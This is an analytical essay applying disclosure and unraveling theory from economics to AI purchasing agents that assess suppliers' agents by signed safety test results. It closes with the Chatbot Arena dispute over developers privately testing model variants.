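Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, studied players who can make certifiable statements about their private information before they play a game. They gave sufficient conditions for the players to reveal everything, with examples in which they do and in which they don't. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, describe the kind of case the 1990 paper relied on. In it, types can be ordered so that every player, whatever its true type, does better if the others believe its type is higher. Each player can also prove that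 its type is at least as high as it really is. The others can then attribute any vague statement to the lowest type that fits it, and unraveling works on each player.

One of their examples is a market in which firms sell the same good and each knows only its own production cost. If a firm's competitors believe its costs are low, they expect it to produce a lot, so they produce less themselves and the firm gets a better price. Every firm therefore wants its competitors to believe its costs are low, so they can treat silence as a sign of high costs. The two agents in the supplier case fit the same pattern if each gives more access the safer the other looks and neither ever minds getting more.

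In some games, not everybody wants to mislead in the same direction. For these games, Hagenbach and colleagues draw an arrow from one of a player's possible types to another if a player of the first type would gain by making everyone believe it was the second. Any message leaves open a set of types that could have sent it. A "worst-case type" in that set has no arrows pointing to it from the others, meaning that none of them would want to pass for it. Being skeptical means attributing the message to such a type. With safety grades, this is the lowest grade that fits the message.

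Full disclosure is then an equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, each type must have its own message for which it is a worst-case type, so that no other type able to send that message would want to. Second, for every message a player could send, including silence, the types able to send it must include a worst-case type. The other players can then deter the message by believing that the worst-case type sent it.

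The second condition can fail when the arrows form a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues give the example of an expert with evidence on which of two policies, A or B, is better for a decision maker. The expert also favors one of the policies, and the decision maker doesn't know which. If she takes silence to mean that A is better, an expert who favors A but has evidence for B gains by staying silent, and the same problem arises if she takes it to mean that B is better. If she can respond to silence by adopting neither policy, she can still obtain the truth, provided that she prefers this to picking one at random and the expert prefers the policy he dislikes to having neither.

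The arrows form no circle if higher types gain more than lower types from passing for a higher type. If a low type would gain by passing for a high one, the high type gains even more from looking high instead of low, so it doesn't want to pass for the low type. Hagenbach and colleagues use this condition to show that experts and voters can disclose everything in a debate before a majority vote, even if they disagree about the proposal.

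Their results establish that full disclosure is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Two agents that make yes-or-no decisions about each other may both stay silent and connect, as in the one-sided case. Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues sought conditions under which every equilibrium is fully revealing. These conditions require that a player always gains when the other side's belief about it improves.

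### Rival senders

Competition between suppliers doesn't always bring out what a single supplier would hide. Grossman regarded the competitive market as the easy case, because good sellers will obviously disclose to set themselves apart from bad ones. His more surprising result was that a monopolist discloses too. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined how much competition adds. It found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' interests, but that otherwise competition is generally not enough. For example, if several suppliers have built their agents on the same flawed model, none of them has a reason to mention the flaw. A purchasing agent that doesn't know to ask about it may never find out, however many suppliers it invites.

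Rivalry leads to more disclosure when rivals hold evidence about each other. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica restate Milgrom and Roberts's result that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. This would solve the yes-or-no problem, because a competitor that held the supplier's signed score of 0.3 would gain by showing it, and universal silence would end. But competitors would need access to each other's results, for instance through a public log of signed scores like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' design.

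More often, each sender has only its own evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model two senders that may each hold a separate piece of evidence on the same question. For example, a supplier and a competitor might each have commissioned a test of the supplier's agent. When disclosing and concealing are both free, each sender discloses exactly the results it would disclose if it were alone, because in either case it aims to leave the receiver with the best impression its own message can give.

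Costs change this, and the direction depends on whether disclosing or concealing is costly. If disclosure is costly, a supplier that is just willing to pay for it must think better of its agent than the purchasing agent would after silence. It therefore expects the competitor's evidence to raise the purchasing agent's belief toward its own. That would give it part of the benefit of disclosing without the cost, so it discloses less than it would without a competitor. If concealment is costly, a supplier that is just willing to conceal has a worse result than the purchasing agent would infer from silence. It expects the competitor's evidence to lower the purchasing agent's belief, so it discloses more than it would without a competitor. As an example of a concealment cost, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that the US road safety regulator fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report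 hundreds of death and injury claims.

When disclosure is costly, adding a second sender can lead the first to withhold evidence that is more useful than what the second provides. A purchasing agent can therefore be worse off hearing from both the supplier and its competitor than from the supplier alone, even though the two want opposite decisions.

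## When can a silent agent pass as one that has no evidence?

Unraveling is incomplete when some agents are untested, because an agent with a poor result can stay silent and pass as one of them. An untested agent can't prove that it is untested, because a laboratory can sign the result of a test it ran but can't confirm that no other laboratory ran one.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why a company manager would withhold something like an earnings forecast, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings themselves. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that this doubt leads to partial disclosure, in which managers release good news and withhold bad news. Investors can't tell whether a silent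 manager has bad news or no news.

### Which agents keep their results to themselves

Suppose a supplier's safety score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and laboratories have tested a share p (the coverage) of all agents, regardless of their scores. The purchasing agent knows p but not which agents hold a result, and it gives more access when it expects a higher score.

Let x* be the score it expects from a silent agent. An agent that holds a result gains by showing it if the score is above x* and by hiding it if the score is below. The silent agents are then of two kinds:

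- untested agents, a share 1 − p of the total, with an average score of 1/2;
- agents hiding a score below x*, a share p·x* of the total, with an average score of x*/2.

The purchasing agent's expectation has to match the average of this mixture:

x* = [(1 − p)·1/2 + p·x*·x*/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x*]

Multiplying out and rearranging gives x*² = (1 − p)(1 − x*)². Taking square roots then gives

x* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

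| Coverage | Cutoff x* | Share of all agents that are silent | Share of silent agents hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

At 99 percent coverage, one agent in 100 is untested but ten are silent, so nine tested agents can pass as untested. Doing so helps them little at this level of coverage, because the purchasing agent treats all ten as having a score of 0.09.

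The untested agents pay for it. With half of the agents tested, an untested agent has an average score of 0.5 and gets the treatment due to a 0.41. The agents hiding a result average 0.21 and get the same treatment. Jung and Kwon's condition for the cutoff expresses this balance for any spread of scores with average μ:

(1 − p)(μ − x*) = p × (average shortfall below x* among tested agents),

where an agent that scores above x* has a shortfall of zero. The left side is what the untested lose and the right side is what the hiders gain.

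There is only one equilibrium here, unlike in the yes-or-no decisions, where universal silence could also last. If there were two, every agent would do at least as well in the one where the purchasing agent values silence more, and untested agents would do strictly better. But the purchasing agent's expectations must be right on average in both, so agents can't do better on average in one than in the other. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, add that x* is the lowest value silence could have under any rule for showing and hiding results. The purchasing agent is still as skeptical as the evidence permits, but its skepticism is limited because some silent agents really are untested.

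Later events can expose an agent that withheld a result. Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may suddenly release information showing that things are not as bad as they feared, which reveals that he already had it. Suppose a similar agent leaks a customer's data, and the purchasing agent's estimate for silent agents drops from 0.41 to 0.3. A supplier with a score of 0.35 now gains by disclosing it, but the date on the signature may show that the supplier had the result earlier.

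Making such a supplier pay damages can lead it to disclose less often. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015), a seller caught withholding information pays the buyer a multiple of the amount by which the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of cases, a higher multiple reduces disclosure. The buyer knows that it may recover some money, so it pays more for an item sold without disclosure, and more sellers then stay silent. With scores as prices and half of the sellers tested, the cutoff below which tested sellers stay silent rises from 0.41 to 0.45 if a seller that withholds can expect to pay back half of what it gains. The result holds only when the expected payment is smaller than the gain, because hiding a bad result loses money if the payment is larger.

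### How much coverage keeps unsafe agents out

Now suppose that agents are either safe or unsafe, that 90 percent are safe, and that the test never errs. Coverage is the same for both types. Safe agents that hold an attestation show it, and unsafe agents that hold a bad result don't. A silent agent is then safe with probability

0.9(1 − p) / [0.9(1 − p) + 0.1].

Out of 1,000 agents, these are silent:

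| Coverage | Safe and silent | Unsafe and silent | Chance that a silent agent is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 74% | 234 | 100 | 70% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

A purchasing agent that requires a 70 percent chance of safety admits every silent agent, including all 100 unsafe ones, until coverage passes about 74 percent. Up to that point the attestations don't change any decisions, so the manufacturer gets nothing from a testing program that covers two thirds of the market. Just past 74 percent, the purchasing agent refuses every silent agent, and more than 200 safe but untested agents lose access along with the 100 unsafe ones. Raising coverage further lets these safe agents back in.

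Testing safe agents makes silence informative, because they then disclose their results and leave the silent group. Testing more unsafe agents doesn't change who is silent, since they stay silent whether or not they have a result. A program that pays for tests would therefore do best to look for safe agents that can't afford one.

If a share s of agents is safe and the purchasing agent needs a probability b, the critical coverage is

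1 − [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − s)/s].

When 80 percent of agents are safe and the bar stays at 70 percent, 42 percent coverage is enough to justify turning silent agents away. When 99 percent are safe, it takes almost 98 percent coverage, because even a small untested group contains more safe agents than there are unsafe ones, and turning the group away loses more than it saves. A higher bar reduces the coverage needed. If an unsafe deal loses four times what a safe deal gains, the bar is 80 percent, and with 90 percent of agents safe the critical coverage falls to 56 percent.

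The table also assumes that safe agents show their attestations, but a situation in which every agent stays silent can persist here, as it can in other yes-or-no decisions. Above 74 percent coverage, the manufacturer can end the silence by announcing that it will refuse silent agents. Below 74 percent, suppliers have reason to doubt the announcement, because the manufacturer would do better by letting silent agents in even if every safe agent with an attestation showed it.

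### When showing a result has a price

An agent may also stay silent because disclosure costs more than it brings. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 studied senders that must pay to disclose evidence the receiver knows they have. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure has a fixed cost c, and x is the lowest score that an agent discloses. The silent agents then have an average score of x/2. An agent with score x does equally well by paying c to get the access due to x or by staying silent, so x − c = x/2 and x = 2c.

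With a disclosure cost of 0.1, agents with results below 0.2 stay silent, and the purchasing agent treats them as having a result of 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. A small cost therefore hides the differences among the worst agents but doesn't let them pass as average. Presenting a stored credential takes an agent seconds, so only agents with very low results should stay silent, unless the result itself contains something they would rather not reveal. Costs matter more when the purchasing agent is also unsure which agents hold a result. If 90 percent of agents hold one, the cutoff for disclosure is 0.24 without a cost and 0.35 with a cost of 0.1.

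*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats missing evidence and costly evidence as one friction. In its model, each sender has a disclosure cost that only it knows. An untested agent has an infinite cost, so Dye's model is the case where costs are either zero or infinite. Jovanovic's and Verrecchia's is the case where everyone has the same cost. A sender with score x and cost c discloses if x − c is at least the payoff from staying silent, which is the average score of the senders that don't disclose.

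They show that if the lowest possible score is 0, full disclosure (unraveling) is an equilibrium if and only if no sender's cost of disclosing exceeds its score. A fixed cost c fails this condition because agents with scores below c would lose by disclosing. The condition also fails if any agents are untested. A fee proportional to the score does satisfy it. If a laboratory took 30 percent of the access a result earned, an agent with score x would keep 0.7x, which is still more than it would get if it stayed silent and the purchasing agent assumed its score was 0.

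For full disclosure to be the only equilibrium, a stricter condition must hold. For every positive value y that silence might earn, the agents that would then stay silent must have an average score below y. With the 30 percent fee, agents with scores below y/0.7 stay silent. Their average is at most y/1.4, which is less than y, so silence loses value round by round until everyone discloses. With a 60 percent fee, agents with scores below y/0.4 stay silent, and for small y their average is y/0.8. That is more than y, so silence stops losing value before everyone discloses, and nobody disclosing is also an equilibrium. Proportional fees below half of the gain therefore harm disclosure less than even a small flat fee does.

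A flat fee doesn't always prevent full disclosure either. *Random Disclosure Costs* includes an example in which scores have no lower limit and very bad ones are fairly common. For any cutoff in the lower half of the scale, the agents below it average 1 less than the cutoff. An agent near the cutoff therefore gains 1 by separating itself from them, so every agent discloses if the cost is less than 1. Something similar could hold for AI agents if the worst of them could do almost unlimited damage, since no careful agent would want to be grouped with them.

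The model also allows full disclosure in an odd way. An untested agent could publicly burn as much money as an average score is worth. No agent with a poor result would gain by copying it, so the purchasing agent could believe that the agent is untested. But the untested agent would end up with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on such an outcome. Their criterion for choosing among equilibria rules out full disclosure if an equilibrium with some silence exists.

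Errors in reading the evidence can encourage disclosure. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), investors see each disclosure with some random noise. They know that firms below a cutoff stay silent, so they never value a firm that discloses at less than the cutoff. A firm exactly at the cutoff therefore looks better than it is. If the cost of disclosing is small, this gain can outweigh it, and every firm discloses. At higher costs there are two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. The same might apply to a purchasing agent that occasionally misreads test reports, provided that its errors are as likely to overstate safety as to understate it and that it allows for them.

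### When the operator decides whether to test

Coverage has been fixed so far, but an operator usually chooses whether to have its agent tested. Suppose the operator doesn't know its agent's score beforehand and nobody else can see whether it ran the test. If the score is below x*, the operator says nothing and loses only the fee. If the score is above x*, which happens with probability 1 − x*, the operator gains (1 − x*)/2 on average. The test is therefore worth (1 − x*)²/2 to the operator before the fee.

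When nobody else tests, silence is worth 0.5 and the test is worth 0.125. The test's value rises to 0.17 at 50 percent coverage, 0.29 at 90 percent, and 0.5 at full coverage. As laboratories test more agents, silence looks worse and an operator will pay more to avoid it.

If the fee is below 0.125, every operator tests, the purchasing agent knows it, and unraveling brings out all the results. This agrees with Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984), where information costs the firm nothing, so the firm obtains it and always discloses it. With a fee between 0.125 and 0.5, the market can settle with nobody testing, because a test would then cost an operator more than it gained, or with everybody testing, because the purchasing agent would then take any operator that refused for the worst.

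In the second outcome, operators as a group pay for tests that leave their average access unchanged, because the average score is 0.5 whether or not anyone measures it. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives sellers more incentive to acquire information than its value to society justifies. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise find that sellers gain nothing on average from testing but pay for it anyway. When testing costs differ, sellers with low costs profit at the expense of those with high costs. The waste is smaller if the purchasing agent uses the results to keep dangerous agents out, or if the developer uses them to repair its agent.

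Requiring operators to show every result weakens their incentive to test. Silence would then mean only that the operator ran no test, so the purchasing agent would rate a silent agent at 0.5. Test results also average 0.5, so no operator in this example would pay for a test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006), firms still gain from testing under such a rule because they can adjust their prices to what they learn, but they test less than they would if they could stay silent about bad results. Either rule can turn out better for society, because voluntary disclosure lets firms hide bad results but also leads to more testing, which gives buyers more good results to see.

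Operators often suspect a problem before they test for it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) describes a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house and could hire a surveyor to check. If she has to pass on the surveyor's report, she may prefer not to hire one. Buyers will then group her with owners of sound houses who skipped the survey because it was expensive. A developer that has seen its agent misbehave in private trials could avoid laboratory testing for the same reason, and truthfully report having no attestation.

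The purchasing agent could ask, "Has anyone tested you?" Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a right to withhold bad results is useless if the law requires a truthful answer to this question, so the right has to include permission to lie. If agents have no enforceable duty of honesty, a tested agent can falsely answer "no", and the purchasing agent can't verify the answer unless it can check a registry of tests.

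Laboratories have their own interest in how many agents they test. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximizing certifier informs some sellers and leaves the others uninformed, which recreates Dye's situation and leads to partial disclosure. A regulator seeking maximum transparency in the market would choose a less precise test that more sellers take, and unraveling would follow. For the manufacturer, a rough test that nearly every safe agent has taken can be more useful than a thorough one that few have.

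Cheaper tests may not be enough to stop a silent agent from passing as one that has no evidence. DeMarzo and colleagues find that nearly all sellers take the test as its cost approaches zero. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), more precise evidence costs more, and of the kinds of evidence possible in equilibrium, the seller ends up with the one that is worst for everyone, even as the cost disappears. The difference matters for AI agents because a developer can usually choose how thorough a test to buy.

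### When the receiver has never heard of the test

Suppose researchers find that agents obey instructions hidden in product photographs, and laboratories begin to test for it. The manufacturer wrote its access policy a year earlier and asks only for a data-leak result. A supplier whose agent fails the new test says nothing about it. The purchasing agent doesn't notice that the result is missing, so its estimate stays at 90 percent even if coverage is 99 percent. At that coverage, a purchasing agent that knew about the test would lower its estimate to 8 percent.

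In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a buyer is unaware that a rating system exists and, by assumption, doesn't change its beliefs when the seller shows no rating. A seller with a below-average rating then prefers to leave the buyer unaware, and unraveling stops after the first round because the buyer can't reason about why the other sellers are silent. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper find more generally that cautious reasoning leads to unraveling when players are aware of everything relevant, but may not when they aren't.

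Li and Schipper's *Disclosure under Unawareness* tested the idea in an experiment. Sellers could disclose verifiable information about two features of a good before buyers decided how many units to buy. Buyers knew of both features in one treatment and were unaware of the second in the other. The results fit the prediction that information unravels only when buyers know of both. But the difference arose because some sellers naively mentioned the unknown feature and confused the buyers, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory's explanation of why unraveling fails.

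The purchasing agent will hear about the test only if someone has a reason to mention it. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, examine a buyer that is unaware of some of the costs its contractor might have. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs disclose them, because otherwise the buyer would offer them nothing acceptable. If it has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, because doing so would make every contractor look worse. Likewise, a supplier whose agent passed the photograph test can gain by mentioning it, but if every agent on the market fails, no supplier will mention it.

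A supplier may also deal with several manufacturers, some of which know about the test. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014), a monopolist is less likely to disclose an adverse product effect when more of its customers are unaware of it, because disclosure would alert them. It discloses more if it can target the information at customers who already know. AI agents can target disclosure precisely, since each exchange is private and counterparts often list the attestations they want. A supplier's agent can answer those that ask about the photograph test and say nothing to the rest. One good supplier that volunteers its result is enough to alert a purchasing agent to the test, but only if the agent remembers it in its next negotiation. If the agent starts each negotiation from the same policy file, it will again infer nothing from the next supplier's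 silence.

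## How much does a passed test show if the agent chose which test to report?

A supplier with several test results can attach only the best one, much as mutual-fund companies advertise the funds that happened to do well.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of cherry-picking with a model that goes back to Milgrom (1981). A sender holds N results and can show at most K of them, perhaps because the receiver has time for only a few or because a third party can verify only a few. For any N and K, there is an equilibrium in which the sender shows its K best results.

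Unraveling still works up to the limit of K results. If a sender shows fewer than K, the receiver assumes that the missing ones are as bad as possible, so the sender shows K. The receiver can't penalize a sender for omitting the other N − K results, because even the safest agent has to omit that many. The receiver can infer only that the omitted results are no better than the worst one shown.

### One pass out of ten

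Suppose that a safe agent passes each test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.30, and that the tests are independent. The purchasing agent starts from even odds that the supplier's agent is safe. If the supplier ran one test and its agent passed, the chance that the agent is safe rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 percent.

Now suppose the supplier ran ten tests and reports only one pass. A safe agent almost always has a pass to report, but so do about 97 percent of unsafe agents, because an unsafe agent fails all ten tests with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The chance that the agent is safe is therefore 1/(1 + 0.97), or 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent the purchasing agent started with.

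If X is the number of tests that an agent passed, the likelihood ratio for K passes chosen from N tests is

P(X ≥ K | safe) / P(X ≥ K | unsafe).

A safe agent still almost always passes at least five of the ten tests, but an unsafe agent does so only 15 percent of the time. An agent that shows five passes therefore has an 87 percent chance of being safe. A supplier that is allowed to show five passes but shows only four reveals that it has exactly four, which almost never happens with a safe agent.

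| Tests run | Chance of safety after one pass | Chance of safety after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | – |
| 5 | 55% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 51% | 87% |
| 20 | 50% | 57% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |

As N grows with K fixed, both probabilities in the ratio approach 1, so the evidence becomes useless. Farina and colleagues prove this for any fixed K and any finite set of grades, provided even the worst type has some chance of getting the best grade. The purchasing agent should therefore ask for a share of passes instead of a fixed number. An unsafe agent has a 0.24 percent chance of passing at least 25 of 50 tests, so 25 passes would raise the probability that the agent is safe to 99.8 percent.

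### When more choice helps the receiver

Choice is less harmful, and sometimes useful, when the test is hard. Suppose a safe agent passes a hard test half the time and an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. The purchasing agent admits every supplier that shows one pass and refuses the rest. With even odds, it makes the right decision this often:

| Tests run | Easy test (95% and 30% pass) | Hard test (50% and 5% pass) |
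|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 53.8% |

Half of the safe agents fail a single hard test. With four attempts, 94 percent of them pass at least once, compared with only 19 percent of unsafe agents. Further attempts mostly help the unsafe agents. Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects of having a larger pool of results to choose from. It lets bad senders imitate good ones more often, but it also makes a poor result more revealing, because a sender shows one only if it has nothing better.

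*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) found that rules limiting the informed side's freedom to choose what to show make disclosures more informative in some circumstances. Such rules don't always help. With the hard test, a rule that allowed only one attempt would make the purchasing agent's decisions worse.

Selective reporting can help the receiver more when tests give graded scores than when they give only a pass or fail. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest scores from a larger pool with the same number of scores drawn at random. They found conditions under which selection always benefits the receiver and others under which it always harms them. In their basic case, a score is the agent's true quality plus a random error, and the receiver sees only the best of N scores.

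If the errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped), the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the agent's true quality. A receiver that knows there were ten scores can subtract this. The corrected score is more precise than a single score, because its standard deviation is only 0.59 instead of 1. With exponential errors, where large positive errors are more common, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24, so the receiver is worse off than with a single score.

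The exact condition uses F(e), the probability that the error is below e. A larger pool helps the receiver if the logarithm of −log F(e) is a concave function of e, and harms it if that function is convex. Di Tillio and colleagues also show that with normal errors the receiver learns the true quality exactly as N grows without limit, because a better agent's best score stays ahead of a worse agent's. The opposite happens with passes, because a pass is the highest possible result and every agent gets one if it tries often enough.

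They apply the result to French teaching examinations, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer. If performance follows a bell curve, the examiners learn more from the chosen subject than from a random one. The errors in an average over several hundred prompts also roughly follow a bell curve if the average isn't close to the top of the scale, so the best of a supplier's ten scores could be good evidence. But the manufacturer has to know that there were ten scores. If it thinks there was only one, it will overrate the agent by about one and a half standard deviations.

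### What people do with selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested the theory with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each pair, a sender and a receiver, had an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. A red urn held balls marked A, B, C and D in shares of 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent, and a yellow urn had the shares reversed. The sender saw the urn's color and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

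In the six treatments, K was 1 or 3 and N was K, 10 or 50. Both players knew these numbers. Each student played 30 rounds in one treatment, always as sender or always as receiver, with a new partner drawn at random each round. The results come from the last 15 rounds. The correlations in the table are between the urn's color and the receiver's guess, so they measure how much receivers learned about the color.

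| Balls shown (K) and held (N) | Share of the K places filled | Receivers' average overestimate, in points out of 100 | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

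When senders had no choice of evidence, they left about a third of the places in their messages empty. The theory allows some empty places, since hiding a D is as good as showing it, but senders hid more than it predicts. When they had ten or fifty balls, they rarely left a place empty and showed their best balls. With A worth 4 points and D worth 1, the average value of a one-ball message rose from 2.31 when the sender held one ball to 3.63 when the sender held ten. More than half of the senders followed the equilibrium strategy in at least 80 percent of the rounds.

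A minority of senders instead showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. They could not lie, but they also avoided true evidence that would mislead, so Farina and colleagues call them deception averse. They made up 9 percent of senders in the 3-of-10 treatment and 17 percent in the 3-of-50 treatment. In the 3-of-10 treatment they earned an average of 32 points a round, against 60 for senders who played the equilibrium. Their behavior explains why a single ball out of fifty carried far more information than the theory predicts.

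The manufacturer shouldn't count on finding suppliers like these. The students who were averse to deception gave up only a little pocket money to avoid it, but an operator that volunteers its agent's failures will lose contracts to one that doesn't.

Receivers partly accounted for selection. When they saw one A, they put the chance that the urn was red at 82 percent on average if the sender held a single ball, which is what the urns imply, and at 64 percent if the sender held fifty. If every sender with fifty balls had shown its best one, the right guess would have been about 50 percent, because nearly all of them had an A to show. A somewhat higher guess was justified because a minority of senders were averse to deception, but receivers were still about 10 points too optimistic. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, another laboratory study of strategic selection, also found that senders behaved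 as predicted but receivers did not.

Receivers misjudged missing evidence about as badly as selected evidence. When a sender showed nothing, they overestimated by 10 points in the 1-of-1 treatment and 15 in the 3-of-3 treatment. When a sender filled the whole message from a larger pool, the error was between 5 and 12 points. Selection still did more damage overall because it was more common. Receivers saw an empty place in about a third of cases when senders had no extra balls to choose from, but when senders had fifty balls, almost every message was selected. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors by assuming that some receivers take messages at face value and infer nothing from what is absent.

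### Why a duty to disclose may not help

The usual remedy for withholding is to require the sender to show K results. In the four treatments with a larger pool, this rule would have changed almost nothing, because senders already showed at least 95 percent of the results it would require. Similarly, if a manufacturer requires every supplier to attach one test result, unsafe suppliers will choose a favorable one.

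Compulsory disclosure would have helped little even without a larger pool. It stops senders from hiding bad results, but it also stops deception-averse senders from withholding a good result that would mislead. Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure for the 1-of-1 treatment. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept reacting to each message as before. It rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average, which is plausible because they would no longer have to interpret silence.

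Requiring more results (raising K) helps more reliably than reducing the number of tests to choose from (N). In theory, raising K always makes the equilibrium more informative, and with ten balls, raising it from 1 to 3 increased the actual correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. The same change did not help with fifty balls, since three results are still few out of fifty. Reducing N, for instance by naming the exact test that a supplier must report, can help or hurt, as the hard test showed. A supplier could also provide a verifiable summary of the whole pool, such as "7 passes out of 10", which takes no more of the receiver's attention than one result does, but whoever signs the summary has to know about all ten tests.

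### Retests that nobody sees

In practice, the purchasing agent seldom knows N. Suppose it believes that half of all suppliers ran the easy test once and half ran it ten times, regardless of how safe their agents are. After seeing one signed pass, it should put the chance that the supplier's agent is safe at 61 percent. If it knew N, that figure would be 76 percent for a supplier that ran the test once and 51 percent for one that ran it ten times. As with coverage, the purchasing agent trusts honest suppliers less because it can't tell them from the others.

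Farina and colleagues extended their model to cover cases where only the sender knows N. They solved a simple case, in which each result is a pass or a fail and the sender shows only one, and the main predictions still held. They assumed that N is set by chance, but an operator can usually decide whether to run the test again.

Suppose one pass earns the supplier access worth V, each test costs c, and the operator knows whether its agent is safe. For an unsafe agent, another attempt is worthwhile if 0.30 × V is greater than c. A failure doesn't change this calculation because nobody else sees it, so an operator that finds the first attempt worthwhile will keep testing until its agent passes, which takes 3.3 tests on average. If c is below 30 percent of V, every unsafe agent eventually passes, so a pass is worthless as evidence. If c is between 30 and 95 percent of V, only safe agents take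 the test, so a pass proves safety.

So an expensive test can be informative partly because its price discourages retesting. But V is the total value of the deals that the result makes possible, and a supplier can show the same credential to all its customers. To discourage retesting, the fee would have to be a large part of the profit from all those deals, which is hard to imagine for an automated test.

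Di Tillio and colleagues examine a sender that secretly chooses the size of its pool. The receiver infers the size and discounts the reported result accordingly. The sender therefore collects more data than it would like, since a smaller pool would get the same discount but a worse best score. They call this a rat race. When errors are bell-shaped and tests are cheap, the receiver does better with one result picked from the sender's large pool than with any number of unselected results that it would have to pay for. When a test only gives a pass or a fail, the race makes a reported pass worthless as evidence.

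Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022) and Emeric Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty* (2009) also examine testing that the receiver can't observe. If the supplier has run only one test, it can't prove that there were no others. If the purchasing agent assumes there were ten, the supplier would have to run more tests and show several passes to earn the trust that its first pass deserved. A log that records every test before its result is known would make those extra tests unnecessary.

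### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena showed how this works with AI models. On this website, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high ranks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under false names, and could choose which one to publish.

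Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They also counted 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic laboratories. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 versions made one model public, which took second place.

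To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated larger pools, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. The gain is about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary in the same section. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

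Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain fades to zero as new votes come in.

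The two sides were partly measuring different things. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, wide enough that the best of 20 identical models would score about 20 points above the average by luck alone. More votes narrow the margins, which is why Arena's figure is smaller. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also includes real differences in quality between versions. Choosing a version that really is better misleads nobody, as long as the developer releases it.

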